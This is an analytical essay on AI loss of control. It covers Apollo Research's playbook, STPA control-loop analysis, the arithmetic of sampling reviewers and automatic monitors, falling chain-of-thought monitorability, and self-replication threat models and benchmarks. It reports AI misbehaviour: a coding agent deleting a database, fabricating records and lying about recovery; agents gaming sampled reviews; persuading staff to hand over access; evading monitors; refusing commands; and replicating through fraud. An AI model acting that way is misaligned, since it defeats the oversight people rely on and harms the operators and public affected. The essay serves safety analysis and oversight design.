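To find out what researchers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for them to estimate its cost. They then used the cost to place each scenario on both axes, reasoning that an event usually costs more if it hurts more people or takes longer to stop. Their scale is logarithmic and runs from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for $550 trillion:

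position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion line falls at 62. Applying the formula to their estimates gives these positions:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Position | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Shutting down a web of automated production causes decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
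| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| A security system locks out administrators across hospitals, banks and ports | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Military AI escalates a conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| AI systems that manage the electricity grid cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
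| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| An AI system copies itself and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, so Stix and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly have bounded scenarios in mind when they write about loss of control. Because no scenario falls below 62, they also infer that the term doesn't cover smaller events, including anything that had happened by then. This inference is weak because people writing about the future of AI have little reason to describe minor accidents in detail. Such accidents would be missing from the sample whether or not the term covers them.

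Using one cost for both axes puts every scenario on a diagonal line, so the chart can't show an event that is devastating but quickly stopped, or one that is small but unstoppable. In the theft scenario, for example, the AI system runs illicit copies of itself and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to interfere. This would be very hard to stop, yet it is plotted lowest because the estimate counts only the stolen money. The email assistant is plotted as slightly more persistent, although people could stop using it once they noticed the problem.

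Some positions on the graph also depend heavily on assumptions. For the email assistant, Stix and colleagues assume that anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among US adults. That is 2.74 million people at $2,305 each in yearly medical costs, or $6.3 billion. If the rise were 0.2 points, the cost would be about $1.3 billion and the scenario would become a deviation. For the blackout, they assume that 5% to 15% of demand in the US and EU goes unmet for three months, which gives a range of $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion. (The playbook misprints the lower figure as billion.) Stix and colleagues call the graph experimental and don't treat its boundaries as exact, but the three degrees are useful vocabulary even without it.

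The method also led Stix and colleagues to exclude human disempowerment, because its outcome is so uncertain. People who gradually handed every important decision to AI might still be alive and even rich, which makes the loss hard to price. However, two of the four extinction scenarios come from arguments about disempowerment. One is Carlsmith's, which they priced as extinction because he names extinction as one possible route.

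### Why they start with access

Stix and colleagues call capabilities and propensities *intrinsic* factors because they belong to the AI system. Stix and colleagues would ideally build on these factors, but they find no agreement on which smaller skills make up each capability. Like the Safety Report, they also find no agreement on which capabilities matter or at what level. For instance, Anthropic set a threshold for AI research ability at fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, while Google DeepMind looked at how much AI had sped up AI progress.

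Apollo Research's playbook therefore turns to three *extrinsic* factors: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Later evidence adds another reason to consider these factors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural evaluation. Such suspicions make behavioural tests less reliable, but they don't affect whether a model has the password to a server.

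The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar features of deployment, but this is not independent support because Stix led the report's loss-of-control chapter (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

*Deployment context* is what people use a system for and where they use it. Transcribing old documents for an army is a very different context from helping it select targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and could spread through complex systems before anyone could respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

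A system needs both an affordance and the matching permission to take an action. One that can open a social media site but isn't authorised to post can only read, and authorisation to post is useless without a connection. Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the affordances its task requires, working out everything each one would make possible, and then granting the fewest permissions that suffice. In their example, an email assistant loses internet access because it can answer messages without it, and loses permission to delete messages because archiving them is enough.

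### An agent in a power utility

Suppose a regional power utility installs an AI agent to help balance supply and demand. The deployment context is high-stakes from the first day because many other services depend on electricity.

At first the agent has only *read access* to sensor data. It looks for early signs of equipment faults and makes recommendations to the operators, two uses of AI in industrial control systems that SecurityWeek lists. The agent can cause a blackout only if it gives bad advice and an operator follows it, so the model joins these two events with an AND gate.

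A year later the utility gives the agent write access, so it can open and close circuit breakers itself. The connection to the control system is the affordance, and the authorisation to operate particular breakers is the permission. The path to harm no longer has to go through the operator, and a single wrong command could cut off power to a town.

The utility then gives the agent *access to payments* to buy electricity from neighbouring networks and hire repair crews. A payment does less immediate damage than a wrong switching command, but money can buy computing power, software and human help. The agent can therefore use this affordance to gain others that the utility never considered.

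"Authorisation" could describe either an instruction to the agent or a limit that the control system enforces, but only an enforced limit removes anything from the fault tree. The coding system that wiped a production database had clear instructions not to change anything, but it still had the access to do so. Similarly, if the utility merely tells its agent to leave the hospital's breaker alone, the pathway stays open. If the control system rejects any command from the agent to operate the breaker, the pathway is closed unless the agent can get around the block.

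### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues expect these restrictions to weaken over time, because wider access will make more capable systems more valuable to companies and governments. They think society will then probably reach a *state of vulnerability*, which they call a necessary precondition for loss of control. In this state, an AI system has, or could get by itself, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it.

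People could bring the state about by misjudging a system, by accepting more risk in return for usefulness, or by trying to keep up with competitors. A system could also bring it about by exploiting security weaknesses to get access that nobody meant it to have. In fault-tree terms, the argument has this structure:

- state of vulnerability = enough capability AND (enough access already OR the ability to get it)
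- loss of control = state of vulnerability AND (misalignment OR pure malfunction)

The first line is a necessary condition almost by definition, since "enough" means enough to cause a loss of control. It is useful because it implies that capability is not sufficient without access, since even a highly capable model can't do anything while it is stored on a disconnected disk.

The second line contains the two triggers, misalignment and *pure malfunction*, which Stix and colleagues call catalysts. A pure malfunction occurs when a system stops working as intended although nothing is wrong with its goals. For example, some older GPT models explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one very rare string of text. A malfunction could be more serious at a power utility. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial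 Intelligence in Operational Technology* that AI models of industrial processes can drift over time. An agent whose model of the network had drifted might cut off a hospital while trying to do exactly what the operators wanted.

Stix and colleagues consider one of two kinds of malfunction necessary for loss of control. This is doubtful, because a system that resists shutdown because its owner told it to is working properly. They mention misuse as a way malfunctions could arise but leave the details out of scope, so this case has no clear place in their model.

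### Would solving alignment be enough?

Stix and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned system wouldn't be safe in a state of vulnerability, because it could still suffer a pure malfunction. To be safe, it would have to run for its entire service life without a serious malfunction, and its developers would have to show this in advance. Apollo Research's online summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), adds that no complex technology has ever met this standard. Stix and colleagues conclude that a state of vulnerability will eventually lead to a loss of control unless people keep preventing it through testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can affect, and emergency plans.

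The fact that no system is perfect doesn't by itself imply that a catastrophic malfunction will eventually happen. That also depends on how the risk changes over time. If the probability of a catastrophic malfunction were 1% every year, the probability of at least one would be about 40% over 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and would keep rising towards certainty. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved each year, the total would stay below 2% however long the system ran. Stix and colleagues have some reason to expect the first pattern, since every new model, use or permission changes the risk and could undo earlier progress.

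A malfunction also doesn't necessarily lead to a loss of control. Most malfunctions do little harm, and an agent that opens the wrong breakers because of a fault has no reason to resist when an engineer disconnects it, whereas a misaligned agent might. A pure malfunction could plausibly cause a severe event, but a persistent one seems less likely unless the failure spreads to other systems or the utility can no longer run its network without the agent. Solving alignment would therefore probably leave some risk of bounded loss of control. The argument that a pure malfunction could lead to human extinction is much weaker.

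### What restrictions cost

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a system's access also makes it less useful. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), one of whom also co-wrote the playbook, try to reduce this loss in a follow-up, *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*. They suggest testing a system on realistic tasks and looking at its wrong answers. The organisation using the system then removes the permissions that the wrong actions require but the right one doesn't.

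Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an intelligence agency with an AI system that handles 11 pages of notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking. An analyst with clearance only for secret material asks for a summary. The system could wrongly mark all the unmarked lines as top secret, mark them all as unclassified, or include them in the summary unmarked. The right response is to leave the unmarked lines out of the summary, suggest markings for them and ask a human classifier to check. Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions and show that removing two of them (editing the notes and summarising unmarked lines) blocks all three mistakes without blocking the right response.

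This works because the right and wrong actions need different permissions. In the power utility they often don't, since an agent needs the same write access to open the right breaker as to open the wrong one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists permissions beyond what the assigned task needs as a hazard, but the utility's agent could have no excess permissions and still black out a region. To prevent that, the utility would have to bring back human approval, limit how many breakers the agent can operate in an hour, or not use it for switching. Each option gives up some of the benefit that led the utility to buy the agent.

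The method also misses any mistake that a system avoids only because it recognises the test.

### When a system can widen its own access

The division into intrinsic and extrinsic factors works best for systems that can't change their own access. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an earlier Apollo Research paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, shows where the division becomes less clear by distinguishing three sets of capabilities. *Absolute* capabilities are everything a system could do with any possible affordances. *Contextual* capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. *Reachable* capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus what it could do with affordances it can get from its current situation. For example, a language model that can't reliably add two six-digit numbers may be able to do so if it has a web browser, because it can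 find a calculator.

The utility's agent might have no access to payments but be able to send email. If it can persuade a clerk to share a password, it could gain access to payments too. The utility's list of permissions would be the same for a much less persuasive agent. Stix and colleagues recognise this problem and advise companies to account for the possibility that a system manipulates users into granting it more access. But a company can't do this without estimating how persuasive its system is, which brings back the capability questions that the framework was meant to avoid.

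A more formal version of the same difficulty appears in a recent preprint. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models the probability that an agent gets outside its authorised limits at a given step as

*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the probability that the agent attempts something outside the limits and *b* is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Say the utility's agent makes such an attempt in 2% of its steps and 10% of the attempts succeed. It then escapes its limits in 0.2% of steps. Halving either number halves the result, and a boundary that always holds reduces it to zero, whatever the agent tends to do.

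That makes a permissive boundary necessary in the model. However, Bouke warns against reading *a* as a property of the agent and *b* as a property of its environment, because the chance of success also depends on which attempts the agent chooses. If the utility switched to a more capable AI model that found the weak points and succeeded 40% of the time, the escape rate would rise to 0.8% even with the same permissions.

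Bouke also examined 22 publicly reported incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that in 20 of them, the environment had let the agent cause an effect outside its limits. This supports the playbook's emphasis on access, but it doesn't show how often boundaries fail, because companies are more likely to report an agent that got out than one that a firewall stopped.

Apollo Research's later paper, *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), explicitly reintroduces the intrinsic factors. It traces how a system that automates AI research could escape control, assuming that the system is highly capable, misaligned and inclined to scheme. Tracing a particular pathway requires assumptions about what a system is able and inclined to do, although a company can reduce the system's access without determining either.

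### Set by people or obtained by the system

People control the access of a system that can't hack, persuade or spend, and the risk changes as they widen or narrow it. Once a system can use one kind of access to get another, its later access depends partly on its other attributes. Generality gives it more ways to try, autonomy gives it time to try them before anyone checks, and copies on other computers would add resources that no single permission controls. How much access a system needs before it can gain more depends on how capable it is. A strong agent with only email access might obtain a company credit card, while a weaker one that was given the card might only waste money.

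Even then, people set the system's initial access. As with Carlsmith's fifth premise, every pathway in which the system itself takes control requires some access, but no particular resource is necessary for all of them.

People can also grant a system all of its access in steps, without ever deciding how much it should have in total. The utility added write access because the operators had come to trust the system after a year of good advice, and it added payment access because the switching had gone well. Each step was reasonable given the one before, but the managers might have refused a request for all three kinds of access on the first day.

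## Opacity and operating speed in control-loop analysis

The power utility's managers kept widening their agent's access because nothing had gone wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in a 2012 book that control often weakens in this way, because people grow complacent after a long period without accidents and their understanding of a system falls behind as it changes. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, even if every part works as intended.

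Suppose the invoice firm's agent pays each valid bill as it arrives, the bank carries out every payment correctly, and the bookkeeper checks the balance every Friday, as the owner asked. If all the suppliers send their bills on the same Monday, the account could be empty by lunchtime even though nothing has broken. An analyst who looked only for faulty parts would miss this risk.

### What a controller needs

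A controller can be a person, an organisation or a machine. It needs feedback about the process it controls, a model of how that process works, a way to decide what to do, and a way to act in time. A driver gets feedback by watching the road, knows roughly how the car handles on ice, decides when to slow down and acts through the brakes. A failure in any of these can cause a crash.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method based on Leveson's model. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draws the control structure, and then looks for four kinds of unsafe control action. For example, a driver might fail to brake, brake unnecessarily, brake too late, or release the brake too soon. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action.

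*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, applies this method to people controlling a system that contains an AI. The researchers expect mistakes in timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid, because AI can act much faster than its human controllers.

The analysis identifies how the AI could make each part of the control loop fail. Each row of its table links a hazard to the control action that went wrong and the AI characteristic behind it. In one row, operators try to use a kill switch on a system whose goals differ from the intended ones, and the system complies only when complying doesn't interfere with its goals. A safety engineer would use the table to trace a hazard to its causes, and a regulator might use it to see what a given characteristic can lead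 to.

Condensed and matched to the seven attributes, their analysis looks like this:

| Part of the loop | How AI could make it fail | Attribute most involved |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Reports are missing, late or false, or people can't interpret them | Opacity |
| Controller's model | People are wrong about the system's goals or abilities, or don't notice that these have changed | Opacity |
| Decisions | People respond too slowly, have poor rules, or depend on the system too much to restrict it | Operating speed, for the slow response |
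| Means of acting | Commands arrive late, or the system rejects them as coming from an impostor | Autonomy |
| Controlled process | The system follows some commands and ignores others | Autonomy |

Opacity damages both the feedback from the system and the controller's model of it. People may underestimate the system and give it safeguards meant for a weaker one, or overestimate it and rely on it for work it can't do. Because of overestimation, opacity can lead to a loss of control even when the AI isn't very capable.

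Speed and opacity also make each other worse. When feedback arrives faster than people can react to it, they have to act on predictions instead, and they will predict badly if they don't understand the system.

The analysis covers only one simple loop, and only while the system is in use. It leaves out interactions between AI agents, so the number of parallel copies isn't a factor. The researchers also didn't compare their framework with other methods. They cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius, which applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

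### A hypothetical surveillance system

The STPA paper works through one hypothetical case of its own, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag any that suggest a bomb plot. The loss to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, compare the flags with information from other sources, and update the agent when it makes mistakes.

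In one scenario, staff add a keyword and the agent becomes less accurate overall, because nobody can predict how the new instruction will interact with what the agent has learned. Opacity causes this failure of the controllers' model. In another scenario, plotters adopt new code words while an update is still waiting for approval. This can happen even if the AI is slow, because it only requires the agency's approval process to be slower than the plotters.

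The agent might also work out which chats staff will sample and behave well only in those.

In a contrasting scenario, staff order the agent to flag a common term, and it refuses because the false alarms would overwhelm the analysts. If the staff force it to comply, they regain control over the agent but make the hazard worse. A count of ignored commands would not show that obeying can be less safe than refusing.

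The researchers found the framework straightforward to apply, and many rows of their general table fitted the case. But they wrote the table and also invented the case, so this is weak evidence of how much people would find with the framework elsewhere. The example shows how opacity and delay could cause harm, but not how often they do.

### Sourbut's account of risk modelling

Oliver Sourbut modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, starting from one of Leveson's general diagrams of a control structure. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay that shares its title with Leveson's book, he describes the approach but reports no probabilities. He reduces the controller's needs to sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

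In his own simplified version, a company's deployment and monitoring systems control the agent, the company's leaders oversee those systems, and regulators, courts and the public oversee the company. An analyst can ask whether each of these layers can sense, understand, decide and act well enough.

For example, a company senses what its agent is doing mainly through logs. If someone tampers with the logs, the company loses that feedback but can still switch the agent off. If the agent copies itself to a computer outside the company's systems, the company loses both the sensing and acting parts of the control loop, because it receives no logs from that computer and cannot switch the copy off. Replication tests can assess whether AI systems are able to do this.

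The layers also work at very different speeds. An engineer might respond to an alert in minutes, while Leveson notes that standards can take years to change. A system could therefore be slow enough for its operator to control but change too fast for its regulator to keep up.

Sourbut thinks AI differs from most controlled processes because it can act on any layer above it. It could tamper with monitoring, influence research or help someone lobby against regulation. Even harmless automation of research would leave fewer people in a position to notice a problem and report it. One breach can make the next easier, so he describes loss of control as unfolding over time, often in vicious cycles. He also thinks AI could strengthen oversight, for example by helping investigators trace which system took an action.

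If a breach at any layer can start such a cycle, the first step doesn't have to involve any particular attribute. Events as different as a failed law and an escaped agent could each weaken control enough for the other to follow.

### How much can reviewers check?

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. An agent acts every 10 seconds, and a person needs 2 minutes to review an action. The agent takes 12 actions in the time one reviewer checks one, so full review requires 12 reviewers. If the company runs 100 agents and keeps the same 12 reviewers, the agents take 600 actions a minute and the reviewers check 6 of them, or 1%. In general:

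share reviewed = (reviewers × seconds between actions) ÷ (agents × seconds per review)

Here the share is (12 × 10) ÷ (100 × 120) = 0.01, or 1%. As with the 300 coding agents, higher speed and more copies both reduce the share. Opacity also reduces it, by making each review take longer. If the agents' explanations became harder to follow and each review took 4 minutes, the share would fall to 0.5%, even with the same number of agents working at the same speed.

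Even when every action is reviewed, the review may come too late. With one agent and 12 reviewers, someone checks every action, but the agent takes another 12 actions before each review is finished.

The company could change how it oversees the 100 agents. Suppose reviewers recognise every harmful action they see, and an automatic monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

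| Arrangement | Actions per minute | Chance of catching one harmful action | When it can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check a random sample | 600 | 1% | About 2 minutes later |
| The monitor alerts reviewers | 600 | 90% | About 2 minutes later |
| The monitor blocks whatever it flags | Up to 600 | 90% | Before it takes effect |
| Reviewers approve every action first | 6 | 100% | Before it takes effect |

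*Sampling* works better against repeated mistakes than against single ones. If a flaw makes everything one agent does harmful, the agent will take about 100 harmful actions on average, over about 17 minutes, before reviewers sample one. If all 100 agents share the same flaw, the first review will reveal it after 2 minutes, but by then they will have taken 1,200 harmful actions. As the surveillance case shows, the agents also mustn't be able to predict which actions will be sampled.

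An *automatic monitor* works at machine speed, but people have to review its alerts. At 600 actions a minute, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 6 alerts a minute, which takes up all the reviewers' time. At 2%, about 360 alerts would be unreviewed after an hour. A blind spot in the monitor is also more serious when the agents are copies of one another, since an action that gets past it once will probably get past it for every agent.

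*Approval in advance* limits the whole group to 6 actions a minute, however many agents there are, so the company would pay for 100 agents and get the output of one. That creates pressure to loosen the rule. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes an example with the coding agent Claude Code. The writer often didn't understand the commands it asked him to approve and soon grew tired of approving them, so he gave it blanket permission for many common ones.

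He still thinks people can supervise agents much as they supervise employees, by delegating routine work and keeping the larger decisions. The example partly supports this, since 9 people could cover all 100 agents if they spent 5 minutes an hour on a summary of each agent's work. But an agent could take 360 actions between checks, so this is safe only if the company can still undo an hour's mistakes.

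### The argument from speed

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* makes a similar point about society as a whole. It uses the stopping distance of a car, which includes the distance covered before the driver reacts. Even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to use them. The same condition applies to any control loop:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until the harm is irreversible

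Opacity lengthens the first two steps. Operating speed shortens the time available.

The full argument is that AI could make events move too fast for people to meaningfully influence them, and that a future nobody is steering will probably be bad. Only one of its four versions is about operating speed, meaning that AI systems act faster than the people they replace. The others are about how quickly developers produce new AI, how quickly AI produces other technologies such as weapons, and how quickly society changes as a result.

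AI Impacts also lists objections. It isn't clear that deliberate steering has had much to do with civilisation's survival so far. The argument would also apply to many other technologies, including some that few people fear. The most important objection for a control loop is that AI can help detect and respond to problems faster. If both sides of the inequality shrink together, people may be no worse off.

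### The Flash Crash

Events in the US stock market on 6 May 2010 tested this. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, although there were few real buyers. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points during the day, mostly within minutes.

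At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Futures prices steadied and then began to rise. Some shares kept trading at absurd prices, including one cent, but most were back near normal by about 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The causes remain disputed, and US prosecutors have blamed part of the crash on a London trader's fake orders.

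The programs followed narrow rules and had no general abilities or long-term goals, but their speed and their effects on one another took prices out of anyone's control for several minutes. The Morris worm also caused a brief loss of control without general abilities or misaligned long-term goals.

The recovery also shows that speed alone did not make the loss permanent. The exchange could still halt trading, none of the programs tried to prevent this, and people could cancel trades afterwards because the trades existed only as records. None of these conditions would hold for a released virus.

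The safeguard supports the objection that faster systems can also allow faster responses. Nobody could have understood the crash and decided what to do within those 14 seconds, but people had made the decision in advance and left a machine to carry it out. This works for a danger that people can describe beforehand, such as a sudden fall in price. It works less well for a general agent, which has too many options for people to describe every danger beforehand.

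### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Opacity has become a more pressing problem as general agents have replaced simpler programs. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that earlier autonomous systems followed known rules. Agents based on language models use methods that people struggle to observe or understand, and they can respond differently to the same input.

Developers have partly made up for this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that reading the chain of thought had become less useful for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models.

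OpenAI says that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In its alignment tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI was testing its own product, but if the results are right, the system became more opaque while its propensities improved.

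OpenAI also says it didn't intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that some experts are concerned about Astra's "looped" design, in which the model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Their greater fear is that other companies will take this design further, until people can't read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

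In the review example, if a less readable chain of thought cut the share of harmful actions the monitor caught from 90% to 60%, the monitor would miss four times as many, with no change in speed or the number of copies. Axios reports that people can't realistically monitor current models without more AI, so a company that loses confidence in its monitor can't simply go back to human review.

### Warning signs

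The Institute for Security and Technology addresses opacity by tracking outward behaviour that might precede a loss of control. It borrows a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. An *indicator* is something to watch for, such as deception, and an *indication* is a documented case of it.

The institute sorts the evidence into levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers see the behaviour only in tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products, level 3 includes consistent patterns across several uses, and level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms no longer work.

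These levels are hard to apply because they combine how common a behaviour is with how serious it is. The coding system that wiped a production database also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. The institute links this incident to deception, self-preservation and scheming. As an isolated incident it belongs at level 2, but three indicators combined in one case are a sign of level 4. The institute takes no formal position on the current level.

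An indicator can also become misleading when the technology changes. The institute treats missing chain-of-thought records as a sign of scheming, but Astra's sparser reasoning may reflect its design or training. An analyst who relied on this sign alone could wrongly conclude that an opaque system is scheming.

Operating speed also limits the method. The institute acknowledges that AI systems can act faster than people can respond, and that at the highest levels there may be too little time to intervene after detecting a problem. Collecting incidents and looking for patterns takes weeks or months, so the method is better suited to a danger that builds up gradually.

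An organisation has to prepare its response to faster dangers in advance. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they can no longer use any systems. Based on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, it also recommends testing agents together as well as separately. After that incident, OpenAI told US lawmakers that it was developing automated shutdown, according to a Reuters report cited in SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*. Both measures improve the controller's ability to act, but they don't make a model easier to understand.

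### Is opacity necessary?

One could argue that people lose control only of what they can't see, because they would stop any dangerous system they understood. Verma (2026) comes close to this view in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, arguing that people can't contain or control what they can't see, and that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind AI's capabilities.

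Her claim makes visibility necessary for control, but control can also be lost without opacity, just as a driver with a perfect view of the road but no brakes will probably crash. Her claim also needs some qualification, since a company can disconnect a server without understanding the model on it. The company does have to know which server the model is on, which becomes difficult if the system has copied itself elsewhere.

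During the Flash Crash, traders could watch prices fall but didn't know why, and regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation. The crash is therefore not a clean example of a visible system that nobody could stop in time. The power utility is a clearer one. Suppose its agent displays every command with an accurate explanation, then opens 40 circuit breakers in two seconds. The engineers immediately understand what it has done and why, but they need three minutes to respond, and the region has already lost power.

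A limit on how many breakers the agent can open per minute would prevent this blackout without making the agent any easier to understand. A defender of the necessity claim could reply that engineers who fully understood the agent would have predicted the blackout. But that changes the meaning of opacity from not knowing what a system is doing to not knowing everything it will do. Almost any accident would then involve opacity, and the claim would do little to help the utility decide what to fix.

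A slow system can also escape control because of opacity alone. If an agent corrupts the utility's backups over two weeks and nobody notices for three weeks, its speed hardly matters. So neither opacity nor speed is necessary for loss of control in general, though each can be necessary for a particular pathway. Opacity is necessary when the system succeeds by hiding something that people would otherwise stop.

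People may also leave a system running because they depend on it too much, even when they see the problem, understand it and have plenty of time to act, as in one scenario in the STPA paper.

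## Self-replication in threat models and tests

Once an agent has copied itself to a computer outside its operator's systems, switching off the original no longer stops the agent. Many threat models single out self-replication for this reason, but the term often lumps together three things: the ability to set up a working copy, the propensity to do so without being asked, and the resources to keep copies running and start more.

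*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by the non-profit METR, defines a system as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it can make money, use it to get computing power, and install and improve itself on new machines. The system doesn't have to be able to escape from its developer, because its weights may already be available to it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much narrower definition, under which a system replicates if it creates a separate running copy with the same functions on a device it already has access to. A system could easily do this without being able to make money.

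The invoice firm's agent, for example, might be able to install itself on a rented server but never try. If it did install a copy, that copy would stop running at the end of the month unless something paid the server bill.

Propensity isn't needed if a person gives the order. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* accordingly allows for replication that a malicious actor starts as well as replication that the model starts by itself. In fault-tree terms:

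- growing population of uncontrolled copies = ability to copy AND (propensity OR instruction) AND enough resources to outpace shutdown

### METR's chain of stages

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes how AI agents that no human controls could become a large population. The pathway has roughly four stages:

1. A capable model gets out of its developer's control, because the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the model copies them out itself.
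2. Copies of the model make money and use it to get more computing power.
3. The copies spread across many hidden sites, so the authorities can't easily shut them all down.
4. The population does large-scale harm.

A developer that keeps its weights secure can stop the chain at the first stage, but that barrier does not exist for a model with openly published weights. METR therefore examined the next two stages closely and found no decisive barrier at either. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It thought the agent population could reach the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers, and that the authorities would struggle to shut it down if the agents managed it competently.

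These figures describe what could happen if the agents were good enough, so they aren't a forecast. The fraud estimate in particular assumes that the agents can compete with experienced criminals while banks and police try to stop them. Several partial obstacles, such as identity checks, frozen accounts and the occasional police raid, could together keep the population of agents small, even if none could do so alone.

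### When a population of copies grows

A population of copies grows only if each copy obtains more than its own running cost before someone shuts it down. The surplus also has to pay for at least one replacement. With invented numbers, suppose a copy costs $50 a day to run and setting up another one costs $200. The average number of new copies that each copy can start is then:

new copies per copy = (daily income − daily running cost) × days before shutdown ÷ set-up cost

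| Daily income | Days before shutdown | Total surplus | New copies per copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 30 | $300 | 1.5 | Grows |
| $60 | 15 | $150 | 0.75 | Shrinks |
| $55 | 30 | $150 | 0.75 | Shrinks |
| $45 | 30 | None | 0 | Dies out |

This number works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. If each copy starts an average of 1.5 more and each generation lasts 30 days, ten copies become about 1,300 after 12 generations, or roughly a year. At 0.75, fewer than one would be left on average by then.

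The authorities can therefore shrink the population without finding every copy at once. In this example, finding copies after 15 days instead of 30 is enough, and so is making fraud a little less profitable. A copy that earns less than it costs to run will disappear even if nobody looks for it.

Growth also can't continue at the same rate indefinitely. Copies that run the same fraud compete for the same victims, and a larger population attracts more attention. An income of $200 million a year would support about 11,000 copies if each cost $50 a day to run, or about 1.1 million at 50 cents a day. The possible size of a population therefore depends heavily on running costs, which may help explain why METR's range is so wide.

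*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that copies that evade detection or make money more efficiently would outcompete the others. This could gradually raise income and lengthen survival, so a population that was shrinking at first might later grow. But selection requires copies to differ, and exact copies of the same weights would differ only in things like their instructions, tools or location unless they could modify themselves.

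### RepliBench and the UK results

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) separately tests the skills that replication requires. Its 20 task families cover four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, setting up a copy on new compute, and keeping it running there. Sourbut, whose account of control loops also covers replication, was a co-author.

The institute tested five models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. Models could often rent cloud computers or copy weights out of a system with simple protections. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

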